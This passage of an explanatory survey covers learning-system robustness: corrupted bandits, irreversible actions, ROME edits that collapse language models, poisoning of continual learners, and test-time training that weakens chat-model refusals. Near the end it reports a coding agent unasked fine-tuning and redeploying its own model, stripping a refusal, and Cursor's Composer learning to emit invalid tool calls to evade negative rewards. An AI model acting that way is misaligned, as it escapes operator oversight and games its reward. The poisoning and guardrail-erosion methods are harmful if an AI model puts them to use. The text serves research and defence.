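- Gupta and colleagues: K × C + the sum of 1/gap

where the gap is how much less an option pays on average than the best one, and the sum covers all the inferior options. In the two-option example the gap is 0.1. If C is 100, the first expression gives 2,000 and the second 210.

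Gupta and colleagues' algorithm never drops an option permanently. It works in rounds, each typically about four times as long as the last, and uses only the previous round's results to choose how often to try each option. A corrupted result therefore loses its influence as the rounds pass. However, the first round is long. With two options, a million steps and a 95% guarantee, the algorithm tries each option about 9,000 times before it favours either, so one altered payoff barely changes an option's average.

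No algorithm can avoid all loss from corruption. Suppose one option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first C steps. The agent can only guess, so it loses about C/2. Researchers have since extended this work to other settings, including cascading bandits, which model how people click on ranked lists such as search results (*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, 2025). But these guarantees are useful only if total corruption is small compared with the length of the run, and they all assume that the agent can return to an option it has neglected.

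### When the agent can't go back

Some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent has no information about which is which.

Random exploration makes a ruinous action more likely. If one of two actions is ruinous, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks it at random on 5% of steps, even if it rates the other action higher. Its chance of avoiding that action for 100 steps is about 0.6%. Restoring the agent from a checkpoint doesn't undo damage outside it, such as a self-driving car's crash.

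Some common measures of regret miss this kind of damage because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell is doing perfectly by that standard, since every action available to it is equally bad.

An agent can avoid some of these trials by asking someone who already knows the answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. Even with a risk of only 0.1% at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is about 0.005%.

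The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor recommends an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would recommend in that second situation. The extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee safety in general unless it keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate. In the worst case, the right action changes so often between neighbouring situations that an agent which seldom asks has to guess most of the time. As the run gets longer, catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it.

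The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent runs such an algorithm, asks the mentor for help at occasional random steps, and trains the algorithm on the answers. It also asks whenever the algorithm proposes an action that the mentor hasn't recommended in any similar situation. Mistakes are rare because of the training, and these extra requests for help keep each one small. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero.

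That share can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. Real situations often take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the limit might allow the agent to ask at almost every step.

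The 2024 work dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could sometimes do while achieving very little. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that also have to earn high rewards, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again asks the mentor for help less and less often.

Both results depend on a good mentor. The agent stores each of the mentor's answers and uses them to decide which actions are familiar enough to take without asking. One wrong answer could therefore make a dangerous action count as familiar in every similar situation, and the agent might take it without asking again.

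## One edited fact that breaks a language model

A single ordinary training example usually has little lasting effect on a large network. The clearest published exception comes from model editing, which changes a fact in a trained language model by calculating new values for some of its weights. After an election, for example, a company might use it to update the president's name without paying to retrain the model. In early 2024, researchers found that one such edit could leave a model unable to write a coherent sentence. They soon explained most of these failures and fixed the code that caused them.

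### How ROME changes a fact

The edits that broke models used ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2-XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of the subject, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones made the right answer more likely again. Some of the most important states were in the middle layers, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject.

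In each of these layers, one weight matrix helps turn the subject into a list of numbers called the key, k. A second matrix, W, turns the key into another list called the value, which is W multiplied by k. Later layers use the value to produce the answer. ROME changes only W, in a single layer, and does so in three steps:

1. It calculates the subject's key, averaged over a set of short random texts placed before the subject, so that the edit also works in other contexts.
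2. It searches for a new value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general idea of the subject as little as possible.
3. It changes W so that the key returns v*.

The formula for the third step is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a matrix summarising the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix, and the bottom is a single number. If we multiply the new W by k, the bottom cancels and the result is Wk + (v* − Wk), which equals v*. Many other matrices would return v*, and ROME uses the one that changes the values of ordinary keys least. In tests on 10,000 facts, GPT-2-XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

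### What one edit did

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, tested ROME and three other editing methods on GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b, open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They took facts from two standard datasets, ZsRE and COUNTERFACT, and applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences after each edit, because running a full set of benchmarks every time would have taken too long. A perplexity of 50 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The original models scored between 37 and 68, and the researchers counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity went above 1,000.

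In a pilot that used ROME to edit GPT-J, the ZsRE edits caused nothing unusual, but some COUNTERFACT edits raised perplexity to extreme levels. In the full experiment, a single ROME edit from COUNTERFACT could collapse any of the three models. The researchers then benchmarked the worst case for each model.

| | Perplexity, before → after | PIQA (guessing: 50%) | Hellaswag (guessing: 25%) | LAMBADA (guessing: 0%) |
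|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68 → 179,838 | 71% → 53% | 40% → 26% | 45% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75% → 52% | 50% → 26% | 61% → 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 78% → 51% | 57% → 26% | 68% → 0.1% |

One edit reduced the models to roughly the level of guessing on PIQA and Hellaswag, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense, and on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Even editing in a true fact can break a model. GPT-J began producing nonsense after it was edited to state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

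Such edits were rare. Of the 21,919 facts in COUNTERFACT, 77 collapsed GPT-2-XL (about one in 285), 85 collapsed GPT-J (about one in 258) and 21 collapsed Llama2-7b (about one in 1,044). But they are much easier to find on purpose. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new false facts that resembled the harmful ones, 469 collapsed GPT-2-XL.

The usual checks could miss the damage. Locality, for example, tests whether an edited model still gives its old answers to unrelated questions. A collapsed copy of GPT-2-XL got a perfect locality score, while a healthy one scored zero. Earlier studies also reported averages over thousands of edits, which hide a failure that affects fewer than one edit in 200.

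Normal use would not repair a collapsed model, because it doesn't change the weights. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024), a collapsed model can no longer take new edits, so more editing doesn't help either. The damage therefore lasts until someone restores the weights, which is unusually easy. ROME adds one matrix to the original weights (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025), so an operator who saved the original weight matrix can put it back and have exactly the same model as before.

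### Why a few facts did so much damage

Gupta and colleagues found nothing in ROME's equations that would explain such large changes, so they looked at its code. They found that it used two versions of the key. One was the average over random texts, k, as the formula requires. The other, which we can call k°, came from the prompt with nothing in front of it. The code calculated

change = (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk°)

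This still makes k° return exactly v*, but the denominator now depends on how well k and k° match. Suppose for simplicity that C has no effect and that k is (3, 1). If k° is also (3, 1), the denominator is 9 + 1 = 10. If k° is (−1, 3.04), the denominator is −3 + 3.04 = 0.04, so the same correction needs a change 250 times as large. The value returned for any other key that overlaps with k then also changes hugely.

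Measurements in a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), fit this explanation. For GPT-2-XL, the fraction's denominator averaged 0.04 for harmful edits and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerator was only about twice as large for harmful edits. GPT-J and Llama2-7b also had far smaller denominators for harmful edits.

But the code mixed the two keys in every edit, and nearly all edits were harmless. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, almost all the harmful ones had a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the". These models represent the first token of any text quite differently from later tokens, so the key for "Canada" with nothing before it hardly matches the key for "Canada" with random text before it. ZsRE is a set of questions, so its subjects probably seldom come first, which may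 be why its edits did no harm in the pilot.

To check this, Yang and colleagues looked at the first tokens of harmless prompts and found the same unusual representations. When they put random text in front of the harmful prompts, the keys looked normal. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for studying edits, reproduced the pattern. An edit placing China in Antarctica multiplied perplexity by 50. Similar harm did not occur with an edit about Sri Lanka, whose name is more than one token, or with one about Germany, where the subject came in the middle of the prompt.

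It is less clear why first tokens are so unusual. One likely reason is that these models process text from left to right, so the first token is processed without any context. The encoder of T5, another language model, processes text in both directions, and its first token is not unusual. The way models encode a token's position explains some of the effect, but not all of it.

Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid this problem because they automatically add a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Even with the marker in place, 21 edits broke Llama2-7b, and all of their subjects ended in a period, as in "Jr." or "Ltd." Yang and colleagues didn't find out why the period matters. The same edits did no serious harm to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b.

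### What the corrected code fixed

Yang and colleagues changed the code to use the averaged key throughout and repeated the harmful edits. Perplexity, which had risen above 10,000 in each model with the old code, now stayed within three points of its original value, even for the unexplained Llama2-7b cases.

However, the edits now often failed. GPT-2-XL gave the new answer in only 5% of the formerly harmful cases, GPT-J in 31% and Llama2-7b in 19%, compared with over 90% for normal edits. The corrected code stores the fact under the averaged key, but a prompt that begins with the subject still produces the unusual first-token key, which doesn't retrieve the fact. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rates to 100%, 100% and 91%. The models still mostly failed on reworded prompts.

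Gupta and colleagues made the same correction and then applied 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. The original code always caused a sudden collapse at some point in such a run, but the corrected version didn't. By the end, the model preferred the new fact to the old one in 98% of cases with the corrected code, compared with 62% with the original. Even with the correction, the model's general abilities declined gradually as edits accumulated.

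### Forcing a fact in

The collapse needed both the mismatched keys and a rule that makes the new fact hold exactly, whatever the cost to everything else. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the aim of such editing methods as a sum to minimise:

λ₁ × error on the new facts + λ₂ × error on what the model already knew

As λ₁ grows without limit, the method becomes like ROME, which allows no error on the new fact. With a finite λ₁, the method can leave out a fact if adding it would do too much harm.

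A model with one weight shows how much this matters. Suppose the new fact has a key of 0.01 and needs its value to rise by 1, while the old knowledge has a key of 1 and needs its value to stay the same. Storing the new fact exactly requires raising the weight by 100, which also raises the old value by 100. If errors on the new fact and the old knowledge count equally, the best increase in the weight is about 0.01, which barely changes the old value but leaves the new fact unlearned.

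Ordinary training is closer to the second case. The step size, the other examples in the batch and any clipping all limit how far one example can move the weights. ROME has no such limit, and whoever runs it can write directly to the weights. The 2024 results show that one fact can wreck a model through a faulty editing tool, but they aren't evidence that a user could do the same by messaging an agent that trains in the usual way.

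Even ordinary fine-tuning can do harm if it trains on one fact at a time. Editing studies often trained on each fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with going through all the facts repeatedly, as normal training does. After training on 1,000 ZsRE facts, Llama-3-8B got 75% right with the first approach and 99.7% with the second. Larger batches then reduced the harm to the model's other abilities.

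### Thousands of edits in a row

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers applied the 107 known harmful facts in a row, and nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. The best current methods can make between 10,000 and 100,000 edits while leaving a model's general abilities largely intact.

Older methods still fail on long runs of ordinary facts. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 COUNTERFACT edits one at a time and found that two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, stopped working on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, calculates each edit independently of earlier ones, and under Liu and colleagues' assumptions its total change to the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit accounts for earlier edits, so its total change can grow only logarithmically. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge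 Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that repeated edits gradually distort the strongest patterns in the weight matrices, and that the model's general abilities depend on these patterns.

Liu and colleagues' own method keeps the total change below a fixed limit. After each edit, it calculates the weights that would have resulted from making all the edits so far at once. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B still gave 91% of the new answers. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5%. But it gave the new answer to reworded prompts only 49% of the time. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also replaces exact constraints with a compromise between new and old knowledge, and its method remained stable for 10,000 edits.

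Yang, Tang and colleagues developed a version of fine-tuning that made 100,000 edits without the model losing its general abilities. For facts that arrive one at a time, they propose adding each new fact to the earlier ones and fine-tuning on the whole set again, which requires keeping the old data.

Some methods have been tested with many more edits, but the evidence for them is weaker. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results for up to 2 million edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for an improved version. Both methods use running averages to scale each edit in line with earlier ones. But Ma and colleagues tested the model's general abilities only up to 30,000 edits. Beyond that, the evidence comes mainly from short factual questions, and they acknowledge that matching the expected words may not show whether an edit worked.

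Another method, GRACE, leaves the original weights alone and keeps the edits in a separate store. In tests on Llama-3 reported in *MEMOIR* (2025), GRACE retained 99% of 15,000 edits and left unrelated answers unchanged, but gave the new answer to only 28% of reworded questions.

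## Models that train on the data they are serving

A company that edits a fact into a model chooses the fact and calculates the new weights itself. A model that trains on the data it is serving learns from the pictures or messages people send it, so an attacker can supply training examples just by using the model. Researchers have tested such attacks on image classifiers that learn one task after another and on chat models that update an adapter after each message. The attacks worked on both but took many inputs, from eleven messages in a chat to thousands of images.

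### Making a classifier forget an old task

Suppose a classifier learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on, without going back to the earlier images. It would normally forget the earlier digits, so designers add some protection. One method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was to the earlier tasks and penalises changes to it. Training then minimises

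error on the new task + λ × the sum of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

where λ sets the strength of the protection.

Suppose a weight was 1 after the old task, the error on the new task is (w − 3)², and λ × importance is 3. The total is lowest at w = 1.5, so the weight moves a quarter of the way from 1 to 3. Now suppose an attacker adds examples that change the error to (w − 11)². The weight again moves a quarter of the way, but that takes it to 3.5, past the 3 it would have reached with clean data and no penalty. The penalty reduces every shift by the same fraction, so a large enough attack can still move the weight far from its old value.

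Another method, generative replay, trains a second network to produce imitations of the old images. The classifier then trains on the imitations while it learns the new task.

In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested two ways to defeat these protections. The simpler one adds mislabelled images from the old task to the data for a later task, so that the classifier learns wrong answers about the old one. The second, PACOL ("poisoning attacks against continual learners"), keeps every label correct. It makes small changes to the later task's own images so that they produce nearly the same gradient as the mislabelled images would.

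Each classifier learned five tasks. The researchers poisoned 1% to 5% of the data for the last two, then measured accuracy on the first. The table gives PACOL's results for an attacker who knew the model's weights.

| Protection and images | Clean | 1% mislabelled | 5% mislabelled | 1% PACOL | 5% PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63% | 61% | 33% | 60% | 56% |
| Replay, rotated digits | 93% | 50% | 17% | 87% | 83% |
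| Replay, digits in pairs | 87% | 23% | 4% | 72% | 66% |
| Replay, house numbers in pairs | 71% | 36% | 15% | 69% | 60% |

Accuracy on the last two tasks hardly changed, so an operator who checked only recent tasks would have noticed nothing. Attackers who couldn't see the weights did nearly as well with PACOL in most of these tests by training a substitute model on other images from the old task and using it to design the changes. On small colour photographs, however, even a 5% share of PACOL images lowered accuracy by less than three points.

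Mislabelled images do far more damage than PACOL's images, but they are easier to detect. Liu and Ditzler tried four standard outlier filters on the rotated digits. The best caught over 98% of the mislabelled images, while none caught more than about 18% of PACOL's.

Even 1% of the data is a lot of inputs. The rotated digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. If each task used all of them, the attacker would have needed about 600 images in each of two tasks. The classifiers with EWC also trained on 640,000 images per task, counting repeats, or about eleven passes through a set that size. Because the poison came in the last two tasks, the experiment doesn't show whether clean training afterwards would have made the damage fade.

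### Poisoning a single task

PACOL's attacker had images from the old task and knew which task to damage. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues considered a much weaker attacker, such as a company that supplies one batch of training images. This attacker can alter the data for one task but can't see the model or any other task's data, and doesn't know when the operator will use the batch.

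A "single task" here still means thousands of images. In one experiment, a classifier learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, two at a time. The strongest attack applied one standard corruption, such as blur, to all 5,000 training images in one of the two classes. The classifier went through each task 200 times, so it trained on corrupted images a million times.

The classifier can then tell the two classes apart by the blur, without learning what the objects look like. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that relying on this false cue also makes later tasks harder to learn. They compared the result with ordinary joint training, in which the classifier sees all ten classes together. The table shows final accuracy when the attack hit the third of the five tasks.

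| | In sequence, clean | In sequence, poisoned | All together, clean | All together, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Poisoned task | 50.2% | 41.9% | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| Later tasks | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

In joint training, the same corrupted images ruined performance only on the poisoned task. When the model learned the tasks in sequence, they lowered performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones, because the classifier trained on the poisoned batch without clean images from other classes to keep its weights from shifting.

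The protection in this experiment was Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the model to keep its outputs on the new images close to what they were before the task. LwF therefore relies on the new images to preserve old knowledge, which may be part of why corrupting them does so much harm.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack corrupted every image in the affected classes, about 2,500 images or 5% of all the training data. Performance fell by 7.1 points on earlier tasks and 7.4 on later ones. Corrupting 4% did much less harm because a fifth of the images in those classes stayed clean, which apparently made the false cue less reliable. An attacker who controls a single image is far below either level.

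When Pawlak and colleagues raised the strength of the protection from 1 to 10, the damage from the attack fell from 12.6 points to 7.4 on later tasks but rose from 3.1 to 7.1 on earlier ones. With weak protection, the classifier forgets much of its earlier learning anyway, so there is less for an attack to destroy.

The damage lasted until the end of the sequence. In the CIFAR-10 results for EWC, accuracy on earlier tasks just after the poisoned task was 22.2% for the clean classifier and 6.3% for the poisoned one. Two clean tasks later, it was 11.6% and 3.7%. The gap halved because the clean classifier forgot more, not because the poisoned one recovered.

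Training a classifier on stored clean images from earlier alongside each new batch is closer to joint training, and Pawlak and colleagues found that this counters the attack. But they point out that the test favors such classifiers, since an attacker limited to one task can't have corrupted the stored images. In practice, some stored images could be poisoned too.

### Detecting a poisoned task

An operator can't rely on the usual accuracy check, because the test images normally come from the same batch as the training images. If the supplier blurred one class, its test images have the same blur, and the classifier scores reasonably well on them.

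Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and examining the model after it trains on the task. If the task looks poisoned, the operator restores the checkpoint and skips that batch. Their detector compares the model's internal activations on the new images before and after training, layer by layer. Poisoned tasks tend to change these activations more than clean tasks do. The alarm threshold comes from an early task that the operator assumes is clean.

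The detector caught 80% of attacks that corrupted a whole task, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%, and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes, with an overall accuracy of 86.2%. But only 8% of the test tasks were poisoned, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. For the half-class attack, these rates mean that in every 100 tasks, the operator would correctly reject about five of the eight poisoned ones and wrongly reject about 11 clean ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful skipping a batch is compared with damaging the model.

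### Chat models that learn from the prompt

A chat model can train on a message without anyone labelling it, by learning to predict the message's words. This is a form of test-time training, which updates a model on the input it is about to process or has just processed. Researchers developed it to help models with unfamiliar material, such as specialist documents. But the updates can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that tendency depends on the weights being updated.

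In the most cautious version, the system restores the original weights after every answer. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that even this version was unsafe. They trained adapters on plainly worded harmful requests and let each model answer each request ten times. The share of requests that got at least one unsafe answer rose from 4% to 17% on average. The largest models, Llama3-70B and Qwen3-32B, changed little.

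The damage was much worse when the attacker could also supply training examples with the beginnings of compliant answers. With five such examples, the average share rose to 95%, and in most configurations a single example substantially weakened the model. The systems in the main tests made up to ten updates on the same examples, so the single-example case is closer to training repeatedly on one item than to a strictly single input. The system discarded the changes after answering, so the damage did not persist.

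Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a service that keeps its updates for a whole conversation. The model answers each message using the conversation so far and its current adapter. The service then trains the adapter for one step to predict the user's message better, and the model uses the updated adapter to answer the next message. The service trains only on what the user wrote, not on the model's answers.

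The service gives surprising messages more weight. If s is the average surprise per token (the logarithm of the perplexity), the weight is

0.1 × e^(s − τ)

for messages with s above the threshold τ, and 0 for the rest. With τ = 0, a message with s = 3 gets a weight of about 2, and one with s = 4 gets about 5.5.

Raising τ from 0 to 3, which divides all the weights by about 20 and skips the most predictable messages, changed the attack's success by at most four percentage points. One likely reason is that the service used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose steps hardly change if all the gradients become 20 times smaller. Scaling down every update equally would therefore give a service little protection against an attacker.

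### How much the updates added

Feng and colleagues tested four open models with about 4 to 8 billion weights each. They prepared 100 conversations, each with eleven messages used to train the adapter and a final harmful request that wasn't used for training. They ran each model through every conversation twice, once with updates on and once with them off. The user's messages were the same both times, but the model's answers could differ. Another model judged whether the last answer gave substantial help with the harmful request.

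With updates off, the models complied with an average of 34% of the final requests. With updates on, they complied with 47%. For these figures, each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled ten answers and counted a request as successful if any of them was unsafe, the average rose from 44% without updates to 66% with them. The conversation alone often misled the models, particularly the two Qwen models, but updating the adapter made every model comply more often.

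Training itself could have caused the increase, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. To test this, the researchers kept the conversations the same but trained the adapter on other texts that did not appear in them. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one unsafe answer out of ten.

| Model | No updates | Trained on the actual messages | Harmless text, same topic | Harmful text, other topic | Harmless text, other topic |
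|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% | 64% | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 85% | 66% | 74% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 51% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 19% | 43% | 14% | 21% | 28% |

Every kind of replacement removed most of the increase. Harmful text on another topic still raised the average by about four points, while the two kinds of harmless text left it almost unchanged. The danger therefore came mainly from training on text that was both harmful and close to the final request. This fits Antonelli and colleagues' result, because their plain prompts were the harmful requests themselves.

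To separate the adapter's effect from the conversation's, the researchers also gave Qwen3-8B the final request with no earlier messages. The original model gave at least one unsafe answer out of ten for 5% of the requests, while the model with the trained adapter did so for 35%. So some of the damage persisted in the weights without the conversation.

When the researchers replaced the conversations with those from two other published attacks, which avoid explicit harmful requests until the end, turning on updates did not consistently make the attacks more successful. In one case it made the attack less successful, with Gemma's share of unsafe requests falling from 64% to 48%.

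In another control, closer to the case of a single input, Feng and colleagues sent the final request at every turn, so the adapter trained on the same item eleven times. The share with at least one unsafe answer in ten rose by at most two points for three of the models, but from 4% to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating one item can evidently damage some models, though it did less damage than the varied conversations. No test measured the effect of a single update on a single message.

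### Screening the messages or the weights

A service can check messages before it trains on them. Feng and colleagues ran each message through Qwen3Guard, a model that labels unsafe text, and ended the conversation at the first warning. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, at about the seventh message on average.

An attacker who knew about the filter might try to write messages that get past it and still poison the adapter. The two attacks that gained nothing from updates suggest this could be difficult, since their messages were less openly harmful and also taught the adapter less. But neither attack was designed to poison an adapter, so a careful attacker might still manage both.

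The other defence was a detector from Antonelli and colleagues that examines the weights. The service keeps a private set of harmful requests with sample answers and measures the model's perplexity on those answers before and after training. If harmful answers have become much less surprising, the update was probably unsafe. The score is

average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

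and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. This had worked well against Antonelli and colleagues' basic attacks. In Feng and colleagues' conversations, it missed all 100 attacks, including the 73 that succeeded with one answer. Recalibrating the threshold didn't help.

The formula shows why a narrow change is so hard to detect. Suppose training makes the model more willing to answer one of 100 test requests and leaves the other 99 unchanged. If the perplexity for that request falls by 10, the average fall is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 0.1. If it falls by 1,000, the average and the standard deviation both grow 100-fold, and the score is still 0.1. The method can only detect changes that affect many requests at once, and these adapters mostly affected one.

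Checking after every message didn't solve the problem either. With the original threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 ordinary conversations.

### If the service kept or shared the adapter

The service discarded the adapter at the end of each conversation and started the next one from the original weights, so the damage lasted only until the conversation ended. Causing it took eleven messages. The attacker was also the user, so the unsafe answer went only to the person who had asked for it.

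If the service kept a separate adapter for each user, the damage would outlast the conversation, though it might fade as the user sent ordinary messages. Jagielski and colleagues found that an image classifier lost most detectable traces of examples it had trained on once after 200 more steps. But an adapter that trains on a few messages a day could take months to make that many updates, and Feng and colleagues didn't test whether later messages repair the damage.

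By the time the filter gives a warning at the seventh message, the adapter has typically trained on about six. Ending the conversation removes those updates only because the service throws the adapter away. A service that keeps the adapter would need to save a copy before each conversation and restore it after a warning, or delay training until it has checked the whole conversation.

A shared adapter would be more serious, since one person's messages could change the answers everyone gets. In the experiment, without any earlier conversation, the original Qwen3-8B complied with 1% of the final requests when it gave one answer. An adapter trained on one attack raised this to 8% for the request it was aimed at, but only to 2.1% for the other 99, so one attack would probably do little to unrelated requests. Many attackers working on different topics could do more, while other users' harmless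 messages might dilute the effect. Periodic resets would limit how long any damage lasted, but would also erase the useful things the adapter had learned.

### Agents that retrain their own model

Some agents update their weights by design. *SIA-W* describes one that first improves its prompts and tools, then trains its model on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying legal charges, the agent scored 16 percentage points higher with both steps than with improved prompts and tools alone.

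An agent may also retrain its model without being asked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, reports experiments in which one open model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into a made-up query language and initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem, but didn't mention training.

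The agent had the model's weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version. It traced the errors to the model, fine-tuned it and replaced the version that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

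Irregular also showed that training of this kind could make the model memorise sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another experiment, the training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Because training and serving used the same weights, these changes affected every service and agent that ran on the model.

So a single routine request could lead to permanent damage without an attacker. This is very different from one bad training example, because the agent assembled a training set and ran the update itself. An operator who kept the old weights could restore them, but would first have to notice that the agent had replaced them. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify its model, and requiring separate evaluation and approval before a retrained model goes into service.

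## Training on user feedback: what one prompt or one user can change

The chat service that Feng and colleagues studied trained on the words people typed. Companies more often train on people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint or a decision to delete the code a model wrote. A reaction only makes something the model has already done more or less likely, without giving it new text to imitate. Companies also usually pool reactions from many people, so one user should find it hard to do much damage. But the company has to decide how much each reaction counts, and a mistake there affects every user.

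### How a reaction becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score called the reward. The coding tool Cursor has an autocomplete feature, Tab, that suggests a programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained it on whether people accepted the suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

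0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The training rule, called a policy gradient, is

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of what the model did)

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and shows a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 that probability is 50%, and the gradient in the formula is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, one accepted suggestion raises w by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375 and the probability to 50.9%. One rejection would instead lower the probability from 50% to 49.7%. If the system averages 10,000 reactions before each update, a single acceptance moves w by less than 0.000004.

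The formula works only for reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next step. In 2025, the release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so there was plenty of data. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

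### Live training of a coding agent

By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, the model behind its coding agent, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through tests, including its own coding benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

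Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. After the training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but the method can produce a new version every five hours, and each one could add to them. Cursor's *Composer* page still listed the method in December 2026. By then, Cursor had become Grok Build and the current model was Composer 2.5.

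Jackson and colleagues found that the rewards were too noisy to be useful without large batches, which also limit one user's influence. For example, if a cycle used 2 billion tokens and each interaction took 20,000, there would be 100,000 interactions, and a user responsible for 50 of them would supply 0.05% of the data.

Large batches don't protect against a mistake in the reward, because the same mistake affects every interaction in the batch. Cursor's engineers reported two such mistakes in training their model Composer. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer writes to read files or run commands. The training system originally discarded any interaction with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by writing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

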